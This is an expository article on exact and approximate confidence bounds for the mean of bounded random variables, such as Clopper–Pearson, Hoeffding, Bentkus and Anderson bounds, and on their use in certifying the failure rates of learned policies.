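# Exact and approximate confidence bounds on the mean of bounded random variables, and their use in certifying learned policies

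## What a bound on a mean guarantees, and what "exact" and "approximate" mean

A confidence bound on a mean is a number computed from a finite sample by a method that places it on the correct side of the true mean with high probability. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published such a method for proportions in 1934, and Wassily Hoeffding published one in 1963 for any quantity confined to a known range. Machine learning researchers use these bounds to certify learned policies, which are rules for choosing actions that a system acquires through training. A certificate usually reads something like "with 95% confidence, this policy fails in at most 1% of episodes". How far it can be trusted depends on the method used to compute the bound. Some methods keep the error rate within the stated level for every sample size and every distribution on the range, while others do so only approximately, usually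 in exchange for a tighter bound.

### Two failures in a hundred runs

Suppose a developer tests a policy in 100 complete, independent runs, and the policy fails in 2. What can the developer conclude about the true failure rate if they accept a 5% risk of being wrong?

Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The score is a bounded random variable, meaning a random quantity that always lies in a fixed range, here from 0 to 1. It could also take values in between, such as the fraction of a task left undone. The 100 scores X₁, …, X₁₀₀ are the sample, and their average, 0.02, is the sample mean. The true mean μ is the value the average would approach if the developer kept running the policy forever under the same conditions. When every score is 0 or 1, μ equals the true failure rate. The error level δ is the largest allowed probability that the bound is wrong, here 0.05, and 1 − δ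 is the confidence level.

An upper bound U is a recipe that turns any sample into a number. It has its guarantee if

P( μ ≤ U(X₁, …, Xₙ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every sample size n and every distribution that the recipe allows. The probability on the left is the coverage, the long-run share of samples for which the bound holds. A lower bound L needs the same property with μ ≥ L. A two-sided interval gives both ends at once, usually by allowing an error of δ/2 on each side, and its width is U − L.

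For 2 failures in 100 runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound on a success or failure rate, gives U = 6.2%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 6.2% of runs, about three times the rate in the test. The two-sided version runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. Its upper end is higher because half of the permitted error is used for the lower end, the claim that the policy fails at least 0.24% of the time, which a safety review is unlikely to dispute. The developer must also have chosen to do 100 runs before testing began. Methods based on the binomial distribution require a fixed number of trials, as *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion* notes, and most of them do not apply if the developer keeps testing until a set number of failures occurs.

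People often misread the probability in the formula. It describes how the bound varies from test to test, while the mean stays fixed. If the developer repeated the test, the policy might fail once, making U 4.7%, or not at all, making U just under 3%, but its true failure rate would be the same. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2015), illustrates this with an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher's method returns 0.8. Reporting that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95 would be a mistake, because the bound and the policy's true performance are now both fixed, so the performance either is at least 0.8 or is not. The researcher should say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound.

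When someone certifies many policies, the error level δ limits the share of all bounds that are wrong, but the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If every candidate is unsafe, for example, every approval is a mistake, however small δ is.

### Error of at most δ, and error of about δ

Statisticians had long distinguished "exact" from approximate intervals for proportions, and Thomas applied the distinction to learned policies. He wanted to use records of older policies to compute a lower bound on the performance of a policy that nobody had yet run. He used concentration inequalities, which describe how closely values computed from a sample cluster around the true mean. He wrote them all in the form P( μ ≥ f(X₁, …, Xₙ, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ, changing only the function f.

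Thomas called an inequality exact if its error rate is guaranteed to be at most δ without additional, possibly false assumptions. He called it approximate if it relies on such an assumption, for instance that roughly normal data are normal, so that the error rate is only about δ. He classified Hoeffding's inequality, three other published bounds and a new one of his own as exact. The methods he classified as approximate were Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which estimates the behavior of the sample mean by redrawing from the sample.

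The error rate of an approximate bound can be far above δ. For any one distribution with some spread, the error rate of a normal bound approaches δ as the sample grows, but the sample size this takes depends on the distribution, which the analyst does not know. A policy with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a failure. The usual normal upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample mean, and both are zero in a sample with no failures. The bound is then 0%, which is below the true failure rate, so its error rate is 13% instead of the nominal 5%. For a policy that fails once in 2,000 runs on average, the error rate with 100 runs is 95%. More runs do not solve the problem, because for every sample size there is some smaller failure rate that makes the error rate just as high. How much this matters depends on the failure limit being claimed.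 Mistaking 1 in 2,000 for zero is harmless if the limit is 5%, but not if it is 1 in 10,000.

Thomas defended approximate bounds. He argued that with hundreds of thousands of records the sample mean is very nearly normal, and that the real environment probably departs from the formal model anyway, for example by changing over time. Assuming normality may then introduce less error than the model itself does. He also pointed out that medical researchers often rely on the bootstrap. His argument seems right for an advertising system with a huge log of past visits. It is much less convincing for a hundred runs with two failures, where normality may well be the worst assumption in the analysis. His point about the formal model also limits what "exact" means. An exact bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so its guarantee does not apply if the runs are not independent or if conditions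 are different after deployment.

In the dissertation, exact methods needed more records than approximate ones to produce a tight bound. That difference is now smaller. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proved that a test Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 is valid. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exact interval from this test is as narrow as the normal interval in large samples.

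### Three meanings of "exact"

From here on, "exact" means guaranteed coverage. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) explains what this means for Gaffke's interval, which is that coverage is at or above the stated level for every sample size, not only as the sample size goes to infinity. The R package *npExact*, available on CRAN, is exact in a similar sense. Its tests give p-values that are correct at the given sample size, and the user must supply known limits on the data.

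Some statisticians reserve "exact" for coverage that equals 1 − δ. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, call an interval valid if its coverage is at least the stated level, exact if its coverage equals that level, and conservative if it is valid but not exact. By these definitions, the Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative. Intervals that are exact at every sample size are rare; their example is Student's interval for normally distributed data. They call an interval "asymptotically exact" if its coverage tends to 1 − δ as the sample grows, as it does for the ordinary normal interval. The same method can therefore be called "approximate" in one literature and "asymptotically exact" in the other.

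Derumigny and colleagues prove that no confidence set for a failure rate can both guarantee coverage of at least 1 − δ and have coverage that converges to 1 − δ uniformly over all rates. The difficulty arises when a policy almost never fails. Nearly every sample of n runs then contains only successes, so nearly every sample gives the same interval. Coverage is close to 100% if that interval contains the true rate and close to zero otherwise. A valid method must therefore have coverage close to 100% for such a policy, even when the target is 95%.

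In its remaining sense, "exact" describes the arithmetic. Some bounds have no closed formula, and software may estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random numbers and counting, which adds simulation error to the sampling error. The manual for R-universe's R package, *Exact Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests for the Mean, Variance and Stochastic Inequality*, uses the phrase "exact solution" for a setting that controls the number of iterations. Abraham avoids simulation and checks the computed endpoints against "exact references" in rational arithmetic, to within 10⁻¹² of the range. Numerical accuracy is independent of whether a bound holds as often as claimed, so software can compute the normal bound to twelve digits and still give a number that is wrong 13% of the time.

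### Why the range needs a known end

No useful exact bound exists without some restriction on the distribution, as *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) showed. Suppose that the score is a cost with no upper limit, and that 100 runs have each cost less than 1. A second policy could behave identically except that one run in 10,000 costs a million, which raises its mean cost by about 100. With probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, a test of 100 runs contains none of these high-cost runs, and the sample looks just as it would for the first policy.

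A valid 95% upper bound must lie above the second policy's mean in at least 95% of samples. Since the two policies produce the same samples 99% of the time, the bound must also lie above 100 in at least 94% of samples from the first policy, whose mean is below 1. If the million becomes a billion, the bound must exceed 100,000 just as often. If the disaster is made rarer as well as larger, the same argument shows that the bound must be infinite in at least 95% of samples, whatever the policy.

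The theorem applies to any family of distributions that includes every possible mean and contains all mixtures of its members. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the corollary for confidence sets: if a set covers the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ throughout the family, it covers every other number with at least that probability too. This holds even if the analyst decides after each observation whether to take another. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) notes that a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over all distributions with a finite mean has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

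Assuming that the variance is finite is not enough, because the policy with the rare disaster has a finite variance too. A known upper limit on the variance would be enough. So would a limit on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is the condition that Derumigny and colleagues use. But such limits are hard to justify from the same small sample. A range is often known from the definition of the score. A failure indicator is 0 or 1, and a fraction of tasks completed cannot exceed 1. The range can also be wider than necessary, at least for the bound in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021). The paper proves that setting the range too wide keeps the guarantee and can only loosen the bound.

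A one-sided bound on the mean needs only one known end of the range. If a reward is never negative, a rare enormous reward can only raise the mean, so a lower bound that was true stays true. A rare bad run can lower the mean only slightly, because the worst possible reward is 0. If one run in 10,000 earns 0 instead of the usual 10, the mean falls by 0.001. Zhu and Duchi's lower bounds rely on nonnegativity alone, for quantities such as revenue per customer that may have no credible upper limit. For the same reason, an upper bound on the mean needs a known upper end. Scores from 0 to 1 have both ends, and an upper bound on the failure rate is 1 minus a lower bound on the success rate.

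### Conservatism and the certifier's two errors

A bound is conservative to the extent that it is looser than its error level requires. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 100 runs is at least 2.95%, even after a test with no failures, so it is never wrong for the earlier policy with a true failure rate of 2%. Its error rate for that policy is 0%, although the error level allows 5%. For a policy that fails in 3% of runs, the error rate jumps to 4.8%. It jumps because the number of failures is a whole number, so the bound can take only certain values. Bounds for general scores can also be conservative because the inequality used to prove the guarantee may be loose for the distribution at hand. When Thomas tried two exact bounds on a skewed distribution, neither was wrong in a million trials.

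Many statisticians have criticized exact methods for being too conservative. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, found that exact intervals tend to cover the true proportion more often than the stated level and the simple normal interval less often. They favored a different approximation whose coverage stays close to that level. Many practitioners still used exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). Coverage that is close to 95% most of the time may be enough for someone who summarizes many surveys, but a certifier has to decide on a single policy, and the approximation may be poor at that policy's unknown failure rate.

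The certifier can make two mistakes, approving an unsafe policy and rejecting a safe one. Suppose the rule is to approve a policy if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, after 100 runs, is at most 5%. The developer's 2 failures pass with the normal bound and do not pass with Clopper–Pearson. The binomial distribution gives the chances of each mistake:

| | Clopper–Pearson (exact) | Normal (approximate) |
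|---|---|---|
| Upper bound after 2 failures | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Most failures that still pass | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of approving a policy that fails in just over 5% of runs | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| Chance of rejecting a policy that fails in 2% of runs | 60% | 32% |

A certifier using the normal bound approves the unsafe policy more than twice as often as the stated error level allows. Using the exact bound keeps that risk under 5%, but the certifier then rejects a policy with less than half the permitted failure rate in three out of five tests. Developers whose safe policies are often rejected have a reason to want a looser standard or to stop testing. The error level limits only the risk of a wrong approval, so to reduce wrong rejections without giving up the guarantee, the certifier needs either more runs or a tighter exact bound.

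## Exact bounds on a success rate from the binomial distribution

The number of failures in a fixed number of independent runs has a distribution with only one unknown. If a policy fails with probability p in each of n runs, the probability of exactly j failures is

P( Bin(n, p) = j ) = C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. This is the binomial distribution, and it holds whatever the policy does inside a run. A developer can therefore try out any value of p and compute how unusual the observed count would be. The Clopper–Pearson bound comes directly from this calculation.

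### Inverting a test

In the earlier example, a policy failed in 2 of 100 runs and the error level was 5%. If the true failure rate were 5%, 11.8% of such tests would have 2 failures or fewer, so the developer cannot rule out that rate. At a failure rate of 6%, the share would be 5.7%, which is still above the error level. At 7%, it would be 2.6%, so the developer rejects that rate. The share is exactly 5% at a failure rate of 6.16%, which is the upper bound. Testing every candidate value and keeping those that are not rejected is called inverting a test.

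In general, the upper bound U after k failures solves

P( Bin(n, U) ≤ k ) = δ,

with U = 1 if every run failed. The lower bound L solves P( Bin(n, L) ≥ k ) = δ, with L = 0 if no run failed. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 in both equations.

The guarantee has a short proof that holds for any n. Let p be the true failure rate. The probability of k or fewer failures falls as the failure rate rises, so U is below p only if P( Bin(n, p) ≤ k ) is less than δ. Let c be the highest count k for which this is true. The bound is wrong only when the test produces c failures or fewer, which has probability less than δ by the definition of c. If there is no such count, the bound is never wrong.

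Software usually computes the bound from the beta distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1. To see the connection, imagine that each run draws a random number evenly from 0 to 1 and fails if the number is below p. The test has at most k failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is above p. That number follows the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k), which gives

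U = the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k),

L = the δ quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

For 2 failures in 100 runs, U is the 95% quantile of Beta(3, 98). Abraham shows that Gaffke's interval reduces to the two-sided version of these formulas when every score is 0 or 1.

After a test without failures, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. For n such runs and an error level of δ, the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The rule slightly overstates the bound, so it is safe to use. The 3 becomes 4.6 at an error level of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence needs 299 runs without a failure.

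### Why the error rate is usually below δ

With 100 runs, the upper bound can take only 101 values. The first four are 2.95%, 4.66%, 6.16% and 7.57%, for zero to three failures. Which of them are too low depends on the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Counts for which the bound is too low | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0% |
| 3% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 4% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4.7% | 0 or 1 | 4.8% |
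| 6% | 0 or 1 | 1.5% |
| 6.2% | 0, 1 or 2 | 4.9% |

As the true failure rate rises from one possible value of the bound to the next, the error rate falls steadily, because a less reliable policy is less likely to produce a very low failure count. Each time the true failure rate passes one of these values, another count leads to a wrong bound and the error rate jumps back to 5%. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that coverage can equal 1 − δ for at most n + 1 failure rates, since there are n + 1 possible counts.

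For a one-sided bound without added randomness, no other formula can use up the rest of the 5%, because every value of the Clopper–Pearson bound is already as low as the guarantee allows. Suppose a statistician lowered the bound after 2 failures from 6.16% to 6.0%, leaving the bounds for 0 and 1 failures below it. A policy with a true failure rate of 6.1% produces 2 failures or fewer in 5.2% of tests, and the new bound would be wrong in all of them, which is more than the 5% allowed.

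The problem is most visible when a system is close to perfect. Voráček studied randomized smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The certifier adds random noise to the input many times, typically 100,000, and counts how often the classifier picks the same class. A lower bound on that share then gives a radius within which the answer is certified not to change. Even if the classifier picks the same class for all n noisy copies, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at error level δ is only δ^(1/n), which is 93% for n = 100 and δ = 0.1%. With normally distributed noise, the radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1, so a slightly lower bound can give a much smaller radius. This is why plots of certified robustness often drop sharply at their far end. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026)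 still builds its certificates on the Clopper–Pearson bound and divides the error level equally among the probabilities it has to bound.

### Filling the gaps with a random number

A random draw can fill the gaps between the possible values of the bound. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, revived a rarely used bound of this kind for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. They bound the success rate from below, which is the same task as bounding the failure rate from above. To the number of successes s they add a number u, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If the true success rate is q, the probability that this sum is no higher than the observed one is

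F(q) = P( Bin(n, q) < s ) + u · P( Bin(n, q) = s ).

The lower bound is the value of q for which F(q) = 1 − δ. F falls as q rises, so a computer can find this value by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Setting u to 0 gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

For 98 successes in 100 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.2% at u = 0 and 5.6% at u = 0.5. As u approaches 1, the bound approaches 4.7%, the Clopper–Pearson bound for a single failure, so the draw of u can lower the bound by at most as much as having one fewer failure would.

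Randomization makes the error rate exactly δ at every true success rate. The bound is also "uniformly most accurate", meaning that for any value below the true success rate, no other exact lower bound is less likely to fall below that value. Voráček proved this for an equivalent construction, following an idea Stevens published in 1950. Vincent and colleagues measure tightness by expected shortage, the average amount by which the lower bound falls short of the true success rate, and report the worst case over all true rates. For 50 runs at 95% confidence, this worst case is 0.118, or about 12 percentage points. The worst case for Clopper–Pearson is always larger, and the difference is most noticeable in small samples.

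If a certifier approves a policy when the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, randomizing the bound lowers the chance of rejecting a policy with a true failure rate of 2% from 60% to 55%. It also raises the chance of approving a policy that fails in just over 5% of runs from 3.7% to the permitted 5%. The gain is small, and the practical drawback is serious. After 2 failures, the policy now passes with a probability of 16%, depending only on the draw, so a developer who secretly repeats the draw will soon get an approval. Fixing the random seed before the test prevents this, but two laboratories with identical results can still reach opposite decisions. After a test without failures, the upper bound on the failure rate also has a 5% chance of being zero. The guarantee allows this, but few safety reviewers would accept it. Schlag (2008), in *Bringing Game Theory to Hypothesis Testing*,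 considers randomized tests of little practical use in themselves and uses them as a benchmark for how much a test without randomness loses.

A common compromise, the mid-P method, replaces the random number by its average, 0.5. Everyone with the same data then gets the same bound, but its confidence level is no longer guaranteed. After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% mid-P upper bound is 2.3%. A policy with a true failure rate of 2.5% has an 8% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and the bound is then too low.

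### Shorter two-sided intervals

Two-sided intervals leave more room for improvement, because Clopper–Pearson limits the error probability to δ/2 on each side, even at failure rates where an error is possible on only one side. After 5 failures in 100 runs, the 95% interval starts at 1.64%. It includes a failure rate of 1.9%, because 5 or more failures would then have a probability of 4.2%, which is above the 2.5% limit for one side. But no test could have too few failures to be consistent with a rate of 1.9%, since even a test with no failures is common at that rate. A method that can use the whole 5% on one side may therefore reject 1.9%, and its interval can start close to 2.0%.

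The Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang intervals take advantage of this unused error while keeping the guarantee. They are the shortest in a specific sense, but *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes them as intricate to program and very computationally intensive. The paper recommends Clopper–Pearson for statistical model checking, which estimates the properties of a system by simulating random runs.

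The shorter two-sided intervals don't help a certifier who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The upper end of any exact two-sided interval is also an exact one-sided bound at the same error level, and no such bound can be lower than the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound unless it uses randomness.

### Turning scores into coin flips

A total of graded scores, such as fractions of a task left undone, does not follow a binomial distribution. Random rounding produces a binomial count by replacing each score x with 1 with probability x and with 0 otherwise. The overall probability of a 1 is then the true mean score μ. If the runs are independent, so are the rounded scores, and the number of 1s in n runs follows Bin(n, μ) exactly for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The analyst can then apply Clopper–Pearson to this number.

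Several researchers discovered this trick independently, beginning with Cucconi in 1968. Schlag (2006), in *Designing Non-Parametric Estimates and Tests for Means*, used it to turn exact tests for 0/1 data into exact tests for any bounded score. In a 2008 paper on game theory, he also proved an optimality result for comparing two means. If a test minimizes the worst-case risk of missing a real difference between 0/1 variables, it still does so when random rounding extends it to graded scores. This is because the distributions that are hardest to tell apart put all their weight on 0 and 1, which rounding leaves unchanged.

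This optimality is for the worst case, however, and real scores can allow much tighter bounds. If a policy leaves exactly 2% of the task undone in every run, its scores do not vary, but after rounding, the number of 1s in 100 runs varies. There is a 13% chance of no 1s, which gives an upper bound of 2.95%, and a 32% chance of three or more, which gives an upper bound of at least 7.6%. Rounding raises the variance of a score to μ(1 − μ), the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ can have. If scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, rounding raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.25. In large samples, the developer would then need about 25 times as many runs to get an equally tight bound.

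*A New Method for Constructing Exact Tests without Making any Assumptions* (Schlag, 2008) removes the luck that randomization adds to a test, using a separate step that the npExact package carries out. The package tests whether the mean is on a given side of a threshold. According to the manual on R-universe, it randomly rounds each score to 0, the threshold or 1 in a way that preserves the mean, then applies a randomized binomial test at a stricter level, θδ, where θ is between 0 and 1. It repeats the rounding at least 5,000 times, averages the probabilities of rejection, and rejects the hypothesis if the average is at least θ.

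This is valid because a single randomized test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most θδ. The rejection probability given the sample therefore averages at most θδ over all possible samples, and by Markov's inequality it reaches θ with probability at most δ. The drawback is that the inner test must use a stricter level. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, that level is 2.5%, and the test must still reject in at least half of the roundings. The package chooses θ to maximize the test's power under its own criterion, and it allows for simulation error when it sets the level. To obtain a confidence bound, the analyst repeats the test for different thresholds and keeps those that it does not reject.

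### Bentkus's inequality

The second way to use the binomial distribution for graded scores involves no random numbers. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, proved that for independent scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and for any whole number t,

P( X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ t ) ≤ e · P( Bin(n, μ) ≥ t ),

where e is about 2.718. An upper bound on the mean needs the same statement for low totals, which follows from replacing each score x by 1 − x:

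P( X₁ + … + Xₙ ≤ k ) ≤ e · P( Bin(n, μ) ≤ k ).

Some factor above 1 is necessary. If two runs each score 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, each has mean 0.55, and their total is at most 1 with probability 0.81. A binomial count from two trials with success probability 0.55 is at most 1 with probability only 0.70.

The proof also replaces each score with a coin flip that has the same mean, but only as a step in the argument. The replacement spreads out the values, which can only raise the average of a convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upward. A tail probability is the average of a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at t and is not convex. Bentkus therefore bounds the step from above with a hinge, a convex function that is 0 up to some point a below t and then rises in a straight line, passing through 1 at t. The probability that the total reaches t is at most the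 average of the hinge for the total, which is at most its average for a binomial count. With the best choice of a, this last average is at most e times the binomial tail. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method*, showed that the hinge gives the best bound this kind of argument can achieve. Hoeffding had used an exponential function instead, which gives a simpler but looser bound.

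The inequality gives an upper confidence bound U if the analyst rounds the total score up to a whole number k and solves e · P( Bin(n, U) ≤ k ) = δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ/e in place of δ, so a 5% error level becomes 1.84%. For 100 runs with a total score of 2, the upper bound rises from 6.2% to 7.4%. With a total of 0, it rises from 2.95% to 3.9%, and the rule of three becomes a rule of four because ln(e/δ) = ln(1/δ) + 1. In large samples, the bound is about 27% farther from the sample mean than the Clopper–Pearson bound would be. Rounding up loosens the bound further when the total is just above a whole number, and Bentkus's own version reduces this effect by interpolating between whole numbers.

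Pelekis and colleagues later reduced the factor for some totals by replacing e with (t − tμ)/(t − nμ), which is below 2 when t is well above the expected total nμ but grows without limit as t approaches it. *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables* (Alvarez, 2024) converted this result into a test for low totals. With a total of 0, the factor is 1 and the upper bound for 100 runs is 2.95%, the same as Clopper–Pearson. With a total of 2, the bound is 6.6%. Alvarez also compared p-values for the claim that a mean loss is below 10%, where a smaller p-value is stronger evidence for the claim. At an observed mean of about 2%, the newer factor gives 0.0024 and Bentkus's gives 0.0053. At about 6%, the newer factor gives the larger p-value, 0.64 compared with 0.56, but both are far too large to support the claim. The analyst should choose the inequality before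 seeing the scores, since taking the better of the two afterward can raise the error rate above δ.

It is unclear how much further the constant could be reduced from e. Bentkus showed that it cannot go below 2 if earlier runs may influence later ones without changing their expected score. For independent runs, he called finding the best constant a very difficult problem. A larger weakness, which even the best constant would not fix, is that the bound depends only on the total score. A hundred runs that each score 0.5 get an upper bound of about 61%, and so do a hundred runs where half score 0 and half score 1.

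## Exact bounds for scores between 0 and 1: Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, Anderson and betting

Hoeffding's 1963 bound, which Bentkus tightened, also depends on the scores only through their total. Later methods use more information from the sample. Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the sample variance, Anderson's bound uses the whole list of scores, and betting methods process the runs one at a time.

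Two samples show how much each method gains. One is the earlier test with 2 failures in 100 runs. The other is a graded test in which 50 runs score 0.4 and 50 score 0.6, so the sample mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. All figures are upper bounds at 95% confidence unless stated otherwise.

### Hoeffding's inequality

An upper bound fails when the sample mean X̄ happens to fall far below the true mean μ. Hoeffding limited the probability of this with Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with average M reaches a value c with probability at most M/c. He applied it to an exponential of the shortfall. For independent runs and any h > 0, this gives

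P( X̄ ≤ μ − t ) ≤ e^(−hnt) · E[e^(h(μ−X₁))] · … · E[e^(h(μ−Xₙ))],

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Hoeffding then proved that each of these averages is at most e^(h²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. The right-hand side becomes e^(−hnt + nh²/8), which is smallest at h = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound

U = X̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

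For scores between 0 and 1, the square root in Hoeffding's bound adds 12.2 percentage points to the average of 100 runs, whatever the scores were. The bound is therefore 14.2% after 2 failures and 62.2% for the graded test. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. For scores between a and b, the square root is multiplied by b − a.

Much of this margin is unnecessary for a reliable policy. The 8 in e^(h²/8) corresponds to a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1, which occurs only if half the runs score 0 and half score 1. A policy that fails in 2% of runs has a variance of about 0.02.

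As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out, Hoeffding's own paper contains a better version. It replaces each score with a coin flip that has the same mean, the step that Bentkus later reused, and computes the exponential average for the coin exactly. The best choice of h then gives, for any x below μ,

P( X̄ ≤ x ) ≤ e^(−n · kl(x, μ)), where

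kl(x, μ) = x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − μ)).

The function kl(x, μ) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and μ. It measures how easily flips of the first coin can be told apart from flips of the second. The upper bound U is the value above X̄ that solves n · kl(X̄, U) = ln(1/δ). This bound is never looser than the square-root form, because kl(x, μ) ≥ 2(x − μ)².

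For 2 failures in 100 runs, the relative-entropy bound is 7.5%, about half of what the square-root form gives. After a test without failures, kl(0, U) is −ln(1 − U), so the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which is the Clopper–Pearson equation, and the bound is 2.95%. The graded test's bound falls only from 62.2% to 62.1%, because a coin with a mean near 0.5 has a variance near 1/4, the value used in the square-root form.

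The remaining gap to Clopper–Pearson, which gives 6.2% after 2 failures, comes from Markov's inequality. If the true failure rate were 7.5%, the chance of 2 or fewer failures would be about 1.8%, but the exponential argument only bounds that chance by 5%.

Solving for U takes a few lines of code. Chen (2010), in *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, avoids even that by replacing the relative entropy with a slightly smaller expression that has an explicit solution. In its one-sided form, with c = 9/(2 ln(1/δ)), the bound is

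U = X̄ + 3/(4 + nc) · [ 1 − 2X̄ + √(1 + nc·X̄(1 − X̄)) ].

This gives 7.7% after 2 failures. There is little reason to use the square-root form for failure rates, since this formula is simple and gives a much tighter bound.

### Adding the sample variance

If an analyst knew the variance σ², inequalities by Bernstein and Bennett would replace the worst case of 1/4 with the true value. The variance is normally as unknown as the mean. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants for bounds that estimate it from the same sample. Phan and colleagues state the resulting upper bound, where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation:

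U = X̄ + σ̂ · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof splits the permitted failure probability δ equally between two steps. The first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true variance is not much larger than the sample variance. The second applies Bennett's inequality with this upper limit on the variance, and fails with probability at most δ/2. This split is why the formula contains ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ).

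The last term covers the possibility that the sample variance is misleadingly small, as it is when a policy has rare failures that the test missed. It is proportional to the range of the score and does not depend on the observed scores. With 100 runs it adds 8.7 percentage points. If 2 of those runs fail, the variance term adds 3.8 points to the observed 2% failure rate, and the bound is 14.5%. This is no better than Hoeffding's square-root form and nearly twice the relative-entropy bound.

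The extra term shrinks like 1/n while Hoeffding's margin shrinks like 1/√n, so the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when there are many runs and the scores vary little. For the graded test with 100 runs, empirical Bernstein gives 61.4%, slightly below Hoeffding's 62.2%. With 1,000 runs split the same way between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives 51.7%, compared with Hoeffding's 53.9%. At 95% confidence with 51 runs or fewer, it is looser than Hoeffding's bound even if every score is identical.

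Maurer and Pontil also used the bound to design a learning method, sample variance penalization. Ordinary training picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the data. Their method adds a penalty for the variance of the loss, so it prefers candidates whose low average is less likely to be luck. They showed that in some situations its expected loss exceeds the best achievable by order 1/n, compared with order 1/√n for ordinary training.

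Even in very large samples, Maurer and Pontil's interval stays somewhat too wide because part of the error probability δ is reserved for estimating the variance. The distance from the sample mean to either end of their two-sided interval approaches σ√(2 ln(4/δ)/n). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas reduced the 4 to a 2, which matches the limit for Bernstein's inequality with a known variance and makes the interval about 8% narrower at 95% confidence. They measure variation by how far each score lies from an average of the scores before it. This lets them derive the interval from a single exponential argument, without reserving error probability for the variance.

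### Anderson's bound on the whole distribution

T. W. Anderson proposed in 1969 to bound the entire distribution first and derive the mean from it. Let F(x) be the probability that a run scores at most x, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of the n observed runs that did. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, for which Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990, limits how far Fₙ can rise above F anywhere on the range:

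P( Fₙ(x) − F(x) ≤ ε for every x ) ≥ 1 − e^(−2nε²),

provided that the error e^(−2nε²) is at most one half. For an error of δ, ε is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same number as Hoeffding's margin.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true F nowhere falls below Fₙ − ε. Many distributions satisfy this condition, and the one with the highest mean takes a share ε of the probability away from the lowest scores and puts it all on 1. Its mean is the upper bound:

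U = 1 − ∫₀¹ max(0, Fₙ(x) − ε) dx.

In the graded test, 12.2% of the probability moves from 0.4 to 1. The mean rises by 0.6 times 12.2 percentage points, so the bound is 57.3%, tighter than the 61.4% from empirical Bernstein. Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's square-root form, because Hoeffding's bound adds the full ε, as if all the moved probability had started at 0, the lowest possible score.

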